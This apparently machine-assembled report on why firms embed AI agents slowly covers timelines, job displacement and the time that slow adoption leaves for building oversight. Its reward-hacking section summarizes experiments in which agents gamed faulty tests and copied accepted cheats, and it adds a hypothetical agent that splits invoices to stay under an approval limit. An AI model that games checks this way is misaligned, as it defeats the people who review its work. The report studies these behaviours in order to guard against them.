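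Genpact reports that it has 180 agents in production and that, in one of its legal entities, about 40% of accounting entries go through without anyone touching them. That share is a useful measure of embedding because it counts work that agents finish. It also suggests that people still do some of the work on more than half of that entity's entries, even though Genpact's business is reorganizing other companies' paperwork.

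### Why firms use less than agents can do

The capability-use gap is the difference between what available AI systems can do and what organizations have them do. Routines are one possible cause, but firms may also have little use for agents, or hold back because agents are expensive, legally risky or unreliable. Each cause should produce a different pattern in the data.

Weak demand probably explains much of the low Census figure. Only 28.2% of US workplaces expect to be using AI in six months, and growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten employees. A roofing company with four workers may have nothing worth giving to an agent. Gallup finds that 44% of employees in technology use AI daily, but in seven of the ten industries it tracks the share is between 8% and 17%. Some of these firms may not know what an agent could do for them, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict. But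 weak demand is a poor explanation for why large firms that have bought agents and want to expand their use can't show what they have gained.

One in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI, and about one in ten said this of agents. The problem was about as common in large organizations as in small ones, so it can't explain why large ones are so far ahead with agents. Organizations that attributed the most profit to AI were about three times as likely as others to say that cost had limited their use of coding agents. High costs therefore seem to be mainly a problem for firms that already use agents heavily. Most respondents also expect their organizations to spend more on AI next year, which would be unlikely if cost were the main obstacle.

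Regulation and liability appear to restrict what agents may do more than they restrict whether people use AI. Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies that might be liable for an agent's actions are stopping. Banks worry, for example, about having to pay when an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Yet 29% of employees in finance use AI every day, more than in any other industry except technology. A bank can let its analysts use a chatbot while refusing to let an agent move money. Hornby's remark is one consultant's impression, but it fits the difference between adopting AI and embedding agents in a firm.

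The effect of unreliable agents is harder to separate from the effect of routines. OpenAI's staff had access to the same agent as its customers, so unreliability alone can't explain why they used it so much more. But the agent's mistakes may do less harm at OpenAI, since faulty code is easier to undo than a wrong payment. OpenAI's staff are also unusually good at noticing when a model has gone wrong. Use grew at OpenAI as its tools improved, and at ChatGPT Enterprise customers over the same period, which suggests that product improvements raise use. A more reliable agent also needs less checking, which makes it easier to fit into an existing routine.

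Survey evidence suggests, but does not prove, that routines are a barrier. Nearly three-quarters of the McKinsey respondents whose organizations profit most from AI said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of it, compared with a quarter of the others. But that group had only 92 people, and a firm that already makes money from AI can better afford to redesign its work. In Genpact's survey, the obstacle executives named most often (46%) was putting the time saved by AI to use. This is an organizational problem, because the AI has already saved the time.

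Gallup found that employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week, but 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that it has transformed how their organization works. An employee can start using AI without much help from a manager, but needs that help to change how several people work together. Part of the gap between the two figures may come from the wording, since people who strongly agree with one statement tend to strongly agree with the next.

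When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it named "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth, Peck reports. But a company that sells AI has an obvious reason to blame its customers, and such filings list almost every conceivable risk. The comparison of engineers inside and outside OpenAI is better evidence, because the tool and the occupation are roughly the same in both groups, yet the gap is more than 60 percentage points. Organizational friction is probably the largest cause of that gap, though price and the staff's interest in their own product must account for some of it. For a small firm that has never bought an agent, weak demand is at least as likely an explanation as organizational friction.

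## What slow adoption implies for AI timelines

Organizational friction delays AI's effect on the economy much more than it delays the development of AI, because the companies that build AI systems aren't waiting for other businesses to reorganize. Forecasts of when AI will arrive often mix up events that could happen decades apart, so people who disagree about the date may be predicting different things.

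### Three timelines

It helps to keep three timelines separate:

- The capability timeline ends when an AI system exists that can do a given kind of work.
- The research timeline ends when AI does most of the work of developing better AI.
- The economic timeline ends when AI has large effects on output, wages or employment.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, similarly distinguish between capability, deployment and social change. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and its human authors checked it.) A researcher might predict that by 2030 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work as well as people can, while an economist might predict no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right.

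In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same odds to the full automation of labor until 2116. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the 69-year difference, but many researchers still seem to have expected a long delay between machines being able to do a job and being used to do it.

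The research timeline has no agreed endpoint. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the "Automated Coder," which a leading AI company reaches when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A company could reach this milestone while people still did much of the research, because research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting them.

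Organizational routines matter mainly for how soon AI transforms the economy, because that requires millions of firms, hospitals and government offices to change how they work, including many that have never looked for a use for AI. Routines matter less for how soon AI does most AI research, which requires change at only a few companies, whose staff know agents better than anyone.

### Adding up the delay

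Suppose the pump manufacturer decides to embed the invoice agent at all ten of its plants. It has to review the product, connect it to the firm's software, redesign the process and then roll it out. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Stage | Months now | If the agent can connect itself | If it also halves redesign and roll-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by lawyers, security staff and managers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
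| Integration with the firm's software | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Redesign of the process | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Roll-out to all the plants | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 25 | 14.5 |

Cutting integration from four months to one is a large technical improvement, but it saves only three of the 28 months. Someone who has just watched an agent learn to use a twenty-year-old accounting program could easily overestimate how much sooner the firm will finish.

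Better agents can shorten the other stages too. An agent can draft a new process, and a firm can copy its instructions to ten plants in seconds. But the treasurer and the production manager still have to agree on what the agent may approve, and the warehouse has to start recording deliveries every day. Even if agents halved the time for redesign and roll-out, the firm would need more than a year.

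A firm could take less than 28 months by overlapping some stages, for instance by redesigning the process while its lawyers read the contract. But the 28 months begin only when a manager decides to start, and a firm that is satisfied with its results may put that off for years.

### How the gap can close suddenly

A fixed delay makes AI use rise later, but not more slowly. Suppose the share of office tasks agents can do follows an S-shaped curve, and firms always give agents the tasks that agents could do 28 months earlier. The percentages are again illustrative.

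| Year | Tasks agents can do | Tasks firms have them do | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 1 | 23% | 3% | 20 |
| 2 | 45% | 7% | 38 |
| 3 | 69% | 18% | 51 |
| 4 | 86% | 37% | 49 |
| 5 | 94% | 62% | 32 |
| 6 | 98% | 81% | 17 |

In year 3, agents can do most office tasks but firms have them do fewer than a fifth. By year 5, firms have them do 62% of tasks. Nothing about the firms has changed, and use is rising steeply, as capability did earlier. An observer in year 3 could therefore reasonably but wrongly conclude that organizations would keep use low for a long time.

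The table also assumes that every improvement in agents takes another 28 months to reach the office. That is too pessimistic for a firm that has already rebuilt a process, because it can replace the model without repeating most of the work. Say the pump manufacturer's first agent handles only the 2,400 clean invoices, which saves 80 of the clerk's 230 hours a month. To install it, the firm has written down its freight rules, named someone in the warehouse to answer questions and set up a way to check samples. When a model comes out that can handle most exceptions, the firm might test it for a month on old invoices and then save 200 hours a month instead of 80.

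AT&T had no such shortcut, since it had to install equipment one city at a time. A firm adopting agents can also start its redesign before the agents are good enough, then install the best model available once the new process is ready. Many firms might do this at about the same time, because they all read about the same models. If so, the use of agents could rise rapidly after years of preparation with few visible results.

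The sudden increases in use at OpenAI and among its business customers in early 2026 fit this picture. But employees can increase their use largely on their own, so the increases are better evidence about adoption than about embedding.

The gap may also close more slowly. A new model may make different mistakes from the old one, and the firm still has to decide whether to raise the agent's approval limit. More importantly, delays differ from firm to firm. If some firms need one year and others need fifteen, total use will rise gradually even if it jumps within each firm. A sudden change is therefore more likely in one industry, where firms have similar software and watch each other, than in the whole economy.

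### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow economic timeline in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to take decades to transform the economy, as those technologies did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, sets out the four steps in their argument:

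1. Invention. Researchers find a new method, such as a better way to train a model.
2. Innovation. Companies use it to build products for particular kinds of work.
3. Adoption. People and firms choose to use the products.
4. Diffusion. Organizations, laws and habits change to suit them.

Each step depends on the ones before it, but the earlier steps also depend on what people learn in the later ones. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because developers had to find out on real roads what could go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess. They point out that much of an organization's knowledge is tacit, so a model can't learn it just by reading.

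"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The paper predicts that safety concerns will slow adoption further in areas where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

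The economist Tyler Cowen is more optimistic about the technology but also expects a slow economic timeline. Cowen (2025) points out in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that work AI doesn't speed up becomes the bottleneck. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would depend on how fast regulators could approve them. Sectors with slow productivity growth, such as government and universities, also tend to take up a growing share of the economy as other things get cheaper, and Cowen doubts that they will adopt AI quickly.

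Cowen estimates that AI will add half a percentage point to annual economic growth. He calls the figure "very much a guess" and bases it partly on the observation that growth in North America has rarely stayed far from 2% for long. If growth would otherwise be 2%, the economy would be about 16% larger after thirty years than without AI. That is a large gain, but few people would notice the difference from one year to the next.

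Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, turns the bottleneck argument into a model of "weak links," in which the tasks that people still do limit what the economy can produce. Jones, a Stanford economist who has since joined Anthropic, concludes that weak links delay AI's effects without preventing them. If AI eventually automates almost all the weak links, growth could exceed 5% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth of 4 to 5% a reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years and more than 10% extremely unlikely.

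The economist Daron Acemoglu predicts in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (July 2026) that AI will be able to fully replace people in less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He argues that firms can adopt such a complex technology only gradually and with many organizational changes. His example is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, dictation software that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers got little benefit from speech recognition for the next two decades because of a corporate takeover, poor marketing choices and software that didn't work well together.

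Acemoglu also doubts that AI will soon be reliable enough to do whole jobs. In posts in early October, he suggested that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" that becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects these posts with replies. The economist Joshua Gans takes Acemoglu's remedy to be confining AI to safe uses, which would deliberately lengthen the economic timeline. Gans objects that this restriction would stop people from discovering what AI is good for.

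These arguments are more convincing about organizations than about what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, but it is no longer modest at the leading AI companies. Acemoglu's 5% depends heavily on which tasks AI can do well. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows how sensitive such forecasts are to their assumptions. In 2024, Acemoglu used the same formula as the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel but reached very different conclusions because his assumptions differed from theirs.

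### The case for a fast change

AI companies seem to face much less friction when they use agents. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company filing that Infobae reported in October. Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, agents already accounted for almost all of the staff's AI use by June.

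The two Anthropic figures measure different things. A company can let AI write nearly all its code while people decide what to build and whether it works, so the 26% figure is better evidence about the research timeline. It is also less certain, because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models. Companies and their staff can misjudge how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is a good reason to want outside measurements.

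Even so, an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast for any organization. One would expect this if routines are easiest to change where people understand the technology, can check the results quickly and want it to succeed.

People who expect a short economic timeline have two further arguments. One is that sufficiently capable systems could overcome the obstacles to their own adoption by learning on the job how each firm works. The other is that competition could speed up adoption. Second Thoughts suggests that nimble startups, or countries with few rules, could adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else, so progress would not have to wait for the slowest firms. The strength of this pressure depends on how easily new firms can take customers from old ones, which varies greatly between industries.

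The record of past forecasts also supports shorter timelines, at least for AI capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the public. Experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof (Live Science, September 2026).

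Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September.

Other reviews found less one-sided errors in AI forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for several tests was close to the result. For example, forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They were far too low on only one of the tests. Progress has also been slower than forecasts of a very fast takeoff. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. They helped write the scenario, so they had little reason to make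 it look too fast.

Forecasters can underestimate AI's capabilities without underestimating its economic effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters did underestimate how much people would use AI at work, but use was still low. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

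In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI adoption is growing rapidly but has had only small effects on jobs and overall productivity so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

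This evidence doesn't settle which side is right about the next ten years, because Narayanan and Kapoor would predict small effects in 2026, and the table above also shows small effects before use rises sharply. It does rule out the idea that better models change the economy as soon as they are released.

### Whether AI research needs everyone else

If slow adoption starved AI companies of money, data or chips, friction in ordinary firms would lengthen the research timeline too.

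Slow adoption has not left AI companies short of money so far. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, more than the $90 billion superforecasters had expected by the end of the year. They earned this while most firms reported little effect from AI, because customers pay for access whether or not they have reorganized around the product. Investors also fund research long before customers pay for it.

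Firms won't keep raising their spending on AI indefinitely if it doesn't help them. If they cut back before their new processes are ready, AI companies could find it harder to raise money just as each new model costs more to develop. Slow changes to organizational routines could therefore eventually delay AI research.

Data depends more on the kind of work. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a proof is correct, so AI companies can generate much of the practice material for coding and mathematics themselves. It can't check whether a buyer at the pump manufacturer agreed to pay for freight. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about feedback therefore applies well to office work but rather poorly to the skills that AI research needs most. AI could become excellent at research while still making mistakes with invoices. Some people expect a superhuman AI programmer to learn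 other kinds of work quickly, which would make that stage brief, but nobody can yet be sure.

AI research depends on the rest of the economy most directly through chips. It also needs data centers and electricity, and other companies have to build all of these. Carollo and colleagues report that data center investment has climbed sharply and pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Chip factories and power stations have their own routines, which an AI company can't speed up just by writing better code. But AI companies need these suppliers to produce more, which they can do without embedding agents in their own operations.

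AI research also has weak links. Suppose Claude could do its 26% of Anthropic's research work instantly, while the rest took as long as before. Research would then take 74% of the original time, making it only about 35% faster. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times as fast. These calculations assume that tasks can't overlap and that experiments don't have to wait for chips. But they show why the labs' figures could rise for some time without dramatically speeding up research, and why the last few tasks would matter so much.

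AI research could therefore advance well ahead of the wider economy, though it would still partly depend on it. How far the economy lagged would depend on how much the resulting systems could shorten firms' delays. In the earlier example, agents that sped up everything except the review still left a delay of 14.5 months. That is short compared with the decades electricity took, but long given how quickly models now improve.

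*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three widely different possible paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The extreme path would require firms to hand over that work within about four years, so many would have to redesign their processes at the same time.

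### What faster adoption would cost workers

A short economic timeline would bring the benefits of AI sooner, but it would also concentrate job losses in fewer years. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) estimates the possible cost by comparing two paths on which AI eventually automates the same amount of work. Going from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one.

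Adoption follows the same equation as the market share of new firms in the earlier example. The number of workers who lose their jobs each year is highest when adoption is halfway through. At that point it equals:

share of work that AI eventually automates × speed of adoption ÷ 4

On the slow path, the speed is about 0.3 and the peak is 2.625% of the workforce a year, which together imply that AI eventually automates 35% of work. If the fast path reaches the same 35% at a speed of about 1.0, its peak is about 8.75% a year.

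Displaced workers have to retrain before taking a new job, and instructors and places are limited. Levy Yeyati's main estimate sets retraining capacity equal to peak job losses on the slow path, 2.625% of the workforce a year. On the fast path, peak job losses are more than three times that capacity. Workers wait longer to retrain and reach the remaining jobs at about the same time, which lowers wages there. Some stop trying and move onto disability benefits or into early retirement.

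The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labor force rises from 8% on the slow path to 26% on the fast one. Levy Yeyati chose the 8% to match data on workers who lost their jobs in the past, so the finding is the increase from that figure.

Faster adoption can still be worthwhile, because everyone gets the productivity gains earlier. For the fast path to break even, full adoption would have to raise labor productivity by a total of 7.2%, counting the value of free time to people who stop working, or 12%, counting only what the economy produces for sale. Automating 35% of work and saving a third of its cost would yield a gain of roughly 12%. The fast path could easily do better than break even if AI turns out to be much cheaper than people, but could fall short if AI is only slightly cheaper.

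Employers may adopt too quickly even when the total gain is small. A worker who joins a long queue for retraining makes everyone else wait longer. Levy Yeyati estimates that one extra job loss at the slow path's peak costs other displaced workers the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. The pump manufacturer would pay none of this cost when it replaced its clerk, so it would have no reason to take the cost into account.

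These results come from a model, and no country has yet had a wave of job losses from AI to test it against. Retraining capacity is fixed in the model, although a government that expected the losses could add places. Some firms would also find other work for their displaced staff, as NUMMI did when it had too few orders, so those workers would never join the queue.

The harm also depends on AI automating a lot of work. If Acemoglu is right that AI will fully replace people in less than 5% of work over ten years, the retraining system in the model could easily handle the average of less than 0.5% a year. The risk is greatest if firms prepare slowly for several years and then automate all at once. Few people would lose their jobs during the preparation, so governments would see little reason to add retraining places before the layoffs began.

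## How much time slow adoption gives to build oversight

If firms take years to embed agents, governments, auditors and the firms themselves have some time to build oversight, meaning ways for people to see, check, correct and answer for what agents do. While few firms rely on agents, a mistake does limited damage and others can learn from it. Lawmakers can write rules, standards bodies can describe good practice, auditors can learn from the first users, and firms can start reporting incidents before agents handle most payments or job applications. But oversight also takes years to build, and some important uses of AI will begin before it is in place.

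### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner made a similar argument about people who use AI to cause harm. A dangerous ability appears first in the best models, which only a few companies can afford to train. The cost of reproducing it then falls quickly, and within a couple of years it may run on a good home computer. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer." During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by making power grids more secure.

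Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay releasing models that anyone can download, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous abilities so that preparation starts sooner.

The page for a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, later described the buffer as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and wide access to it. By that definition, firms have a short buffer, because they can often buy a new model soon after its developer finishes it. Organizational friction adds time after that, because a firm that can buy an agent still has to embed it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had an earlier idea that fits this situation better. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, they urged governments and others to reduce the harm expected from an AI capability at a given level of diffusion. That includes harm from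 agents that firms already use.

Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or if the necessary changes are very hard to make. Toner's argument also does not cover the risk that people lose control of AI. People have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. People overseeing agents in firms must watch for misbehavior by the agents as well as misuse, so only part of Toner's argument applies to their work.

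### Calculating the window

The time available for oversight can be written as a simple subtraction:

window = months until agents are widely embedded − months needed to build oversight

A positive window means that oversight is ready before agents are widely embedded. Suppose "widely embedded" means that firms have agents do half of all office tasks. In the earlier example of a 28-month delay, agents were able to do half of those tasks after about 26.5 months. The delay fell to 14.5 months if agents could speed up most of the installation. Suppose also that oversight takes 48 months to build. These figures are all illustrative.

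| | Slow firms | Fast firms |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can do half of office tasks | month 26.5 | month 26.5 |
| Delay before firms have them do it | 28 months | 14.5 months |
| Agents are widely embedded | month 54.5 | month 41 |
| Oversight is ready | month 48 | month 48 |
| Window | +6.5 months | −7 months |
| Tasks that agents do when oversight is ready | 37% | 64% |

The two cases differ only in how quickly firms reorganize. Oversight arrives half a year early if they reorganize slowly and seven months late if they reorganize quickly.

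Even a positive window is only partly reassuring. Agents in slow firms are already doing 37% of office tasks by the time oversight is ready (last row), and the firms that moved first have had years to get used to working without it. The window also shrinks by a month for every month a government delays starting, so a seven-month delay would eliminate it for slow firms too.

It is also more useful to estimate the time available to build oversight for one kind of work at a time than for the whole economy. Programmers at AI companies already rely on agents, while many hospitals may not for years.

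### Regulators have routines too

Forty-eight months may be too optimistic, because regulators, standards bodies and auditors have routines of their own that can slow them down. For example, the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in 2021, and the final version came out in July 2024. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan.

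Companies need technical standards to know how to meet these duties, and the law presumes that a company following the official standards complies. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timetable updated in October 2026, records that the bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline that August. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management at organizations that provide AI systems. The others are still in development.

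Member states were also late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the law. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed the main duties, which were due to start on August 2, 2026. They apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as surgical robots. The December 2027 date is 55 months after the request for standards. If oversight took that long in the example above, it would be two weeks late even with slow firms, and 14 months late with fast ones.

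In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks that the law demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are mostly cosmetic, and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time." In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

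Regulators probably lack absorptive capacity too. Like firms, they need people who understand both AI and the work it does, but they must compete for these people with AI companies that pay much better.

The EU's lawmakers at least began before agents like today's existed, so much of the time needed to build oversight has already passed. As of December 2026, the duties for hiring and credit are only a year away, unless the EU postpones them again. Some oversight is even older, since tax authorities and auditors already expect a firm to show that its payments are genuine, whether a clerk or an agent approved them.

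Regulators can't learn everything they need to know before firms adopt agents. An incident-reporting system will collect few reports while hardly anyone uses agents, and a standard written without that experience may cover the wrong risks. However early regulators start, they therefore have to build some of the oversight after firms begin embedding agents. Slow adoption still helps, because it lengthens the period in which there are enough agents to learn from but not yet enough to do widespread harm.

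### AI companies and employees who don't wait

Slow adoption at other organizations gives no extra time to oversee AI companies, which use their newest models first, including for AI research. If a model with a hidden flaw helps train its successor, the flaw could spread to the successor long before other organizations finish reviewing their contracts for AI agents.

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so outsiders can watch each of them closely, whereas no government could put an evaluator in every firm that buys an agent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. But the evaluators have to be in place soon, because in AI research the time that slow adoption gives may already have run out.

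Employees can also start using agents without approval, before there are rules for them. The clerk at the pump manufacturer could give a month of invoices to an agent on a personal account, and the production manager could ask the same agent to check Thursday's batch. The firm's records would show that two people had checked every invoice. An auditor would find nothing wrong, and nobody would report the agent's mistakes as AI incidents.

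It is hard to know how common this is, because employees who break a rule have little reason to admit it. Gallup's figures don't show how common it is, because most of the employees who use AI at work could be in organizations that have introduced it. OpenAI's records suggest that few people were using its agent on personal accounts in June 2026, though use of the agent was growing fast.

An unofficial agent usually has no more access than the employee who runs it, so the firm's existing payment limits still offer some protection. A firm can also give staff an approved agent that keeps a record of its work. That should work better than a ban, because staff no longer have to hide their use of an agent. Neither measure requires waiting for a law, but a firm that puts off its policy until it is ready to embed agents officially will probably be too late.

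### Checks that disappear in a redesign

Even a firm that embeds agents openly may lose oversight it already had. Old routines often contain checks that nobody designed as checks. For example, when a supplier changes its bank account, a clerk may call a contact whose voice they recognize. A second approver can also look like pure delay to someone trying to speed up the process.

Suppose that 60 of the pump manufacturer's 3,000 monthly invoices contain a serious error. The clerk catches 90% of the errors, and a careful second approver catches 90% of those that remain. On average, 0.6 errors a month get through. The firm then replaces both people with an agent that catches 95%. The agent is better than either person, but three errors a month now get through, five times as many as before. (The figures are illustrative.)

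Running the same agent twice may not help much, because the second run is likely to miss the same errors as the first. The old arrangement of a clerk and an approver worked well because the two made different mistakes.

Many old checks are weaker than they look. The production manager approves most invoices without reading them, so a redesign could replace that signature with something better, such as a random sample that someone must examine. But firms can also lose useful checks without noticing. Older American factories dropped performance reviews with frontline workers after adopting AI, which seems to have hurt the factories. Before removing a step, a firm should ask what errors it has caught.

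### Why the first redesign matters most

A firm that forgets to include a check may find it surprisingly hard to add one later. In *Windows of Opportunity* (1994), Marcie Tyre and Wanda Orlikowski studied when people adapt new technology, using evidence from three manufacturing and service organizations that had introduced it for their everyday operations. Other researchers had often described adaptation as gradual and continuous, so Tyre and Orlikowski looked at how the changes were spread over time.

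Tyre and Orlikowski found that users changed a new technology and the way they worked with it mostly in a fairly brief period after its introduction. As users gained experience, their use became routine, which limited further changes. *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, the pair's article for managers, explains that people come to take the technology and their habits around it for granted, build both into standard procedures, and then concentrate on getting the work done. Later, an unresolved problem or a new challenge may start another burst of changes.

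Three organizations are too few to show how long this period lasts elsewhere, and the study predates AI agents by three decades. An agent's software also changes much more often than a machine tool, which may give firms more chances to reconsider. But the finding is consistent with what Nelson and Winter wrote about truces. While a firm is installing an agent, the treasurer, the buyers and the production manager are already negotiating over who may approve what. Adding an approval step two years later would reopen a settled question and slow a process people rely on.

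Oversight is therefore probably easiest to build into a firm's first redesign. This leaves less time than the subtraction above suggests, because each firm's deadline comes when its own habits become fixed, however few other firms are using agents by then.

The EU's timetable makes this worse. High-risk systems already on the market or in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a supplier that sells one copy of a hiring system before December 2, 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. Many suppliers will soon want to change their products anyway and will lose the exemption, but until then, firms with the oldest routines may have the fewest legal duties.

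### How agents pick up accepted cheating

Agents can also learn bad habits from work that a system has accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct solutions failed it. Their instructions were not to get around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem. Agents cheated by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

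Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a shared record of each other's work. In this record, an automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. A firm could easily include a similar sentence in an agent's instructions, since it only describes how approval works.

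A warning helped much more when it came before the record labeled the cheat as accepted. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82% if the record had already labeled it as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%, a much smaller effect than one would want from an audit.

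Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop later agents from cheating either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. These agents may have learned a working method from the example, even though it also showed that the reviewer disapproved.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors, with no labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after cheating first spread, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% in networks where the honest agents posted warnings.

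Suppose the pump manufacturer lets its agents approve invoices up to €5,000. One agent splits the valve supplier's €10,400 invoice into three parts, and the payment system accepts them all. If other agents consult past payments to learn how the firm handles invoices, they may start splitting them too. A manager who notices after six months would have to correct the agents, the payment history and perhaps some suppliers.

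The experiments don't show how often this would happen in a firm. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and most of the agents used a single OpenAI model. Results also differed greatly between models. When it could see an accepted cheat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat.

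An agent's habits may also be easier to break than a person's. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. A firm can start a new session in seconds, which it can't do with its staff, but it would also have to remove the bad examples from any records the new agent reads.

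Tyre and Orlikowski's findings and the experiments together give a firm two reasons to have its checks working before agents start. Once people have settled into a routine, they will resist new checks, and agents may already have copied whatever the old checks let through. Vaid recommends that a system accept only work that passes tests the agents can't see. For invoices, a person could regularly compare a few approved payments with what arrived at the warehouse.

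### Which rules reach firms

Much of what governments and AI companies are doing with this time applies to companies that build AI. The main European duties and the proposed waiting period apply to quite different organizations.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to support staff's understanding of AI | In force since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 | Firms that use or supply AI |
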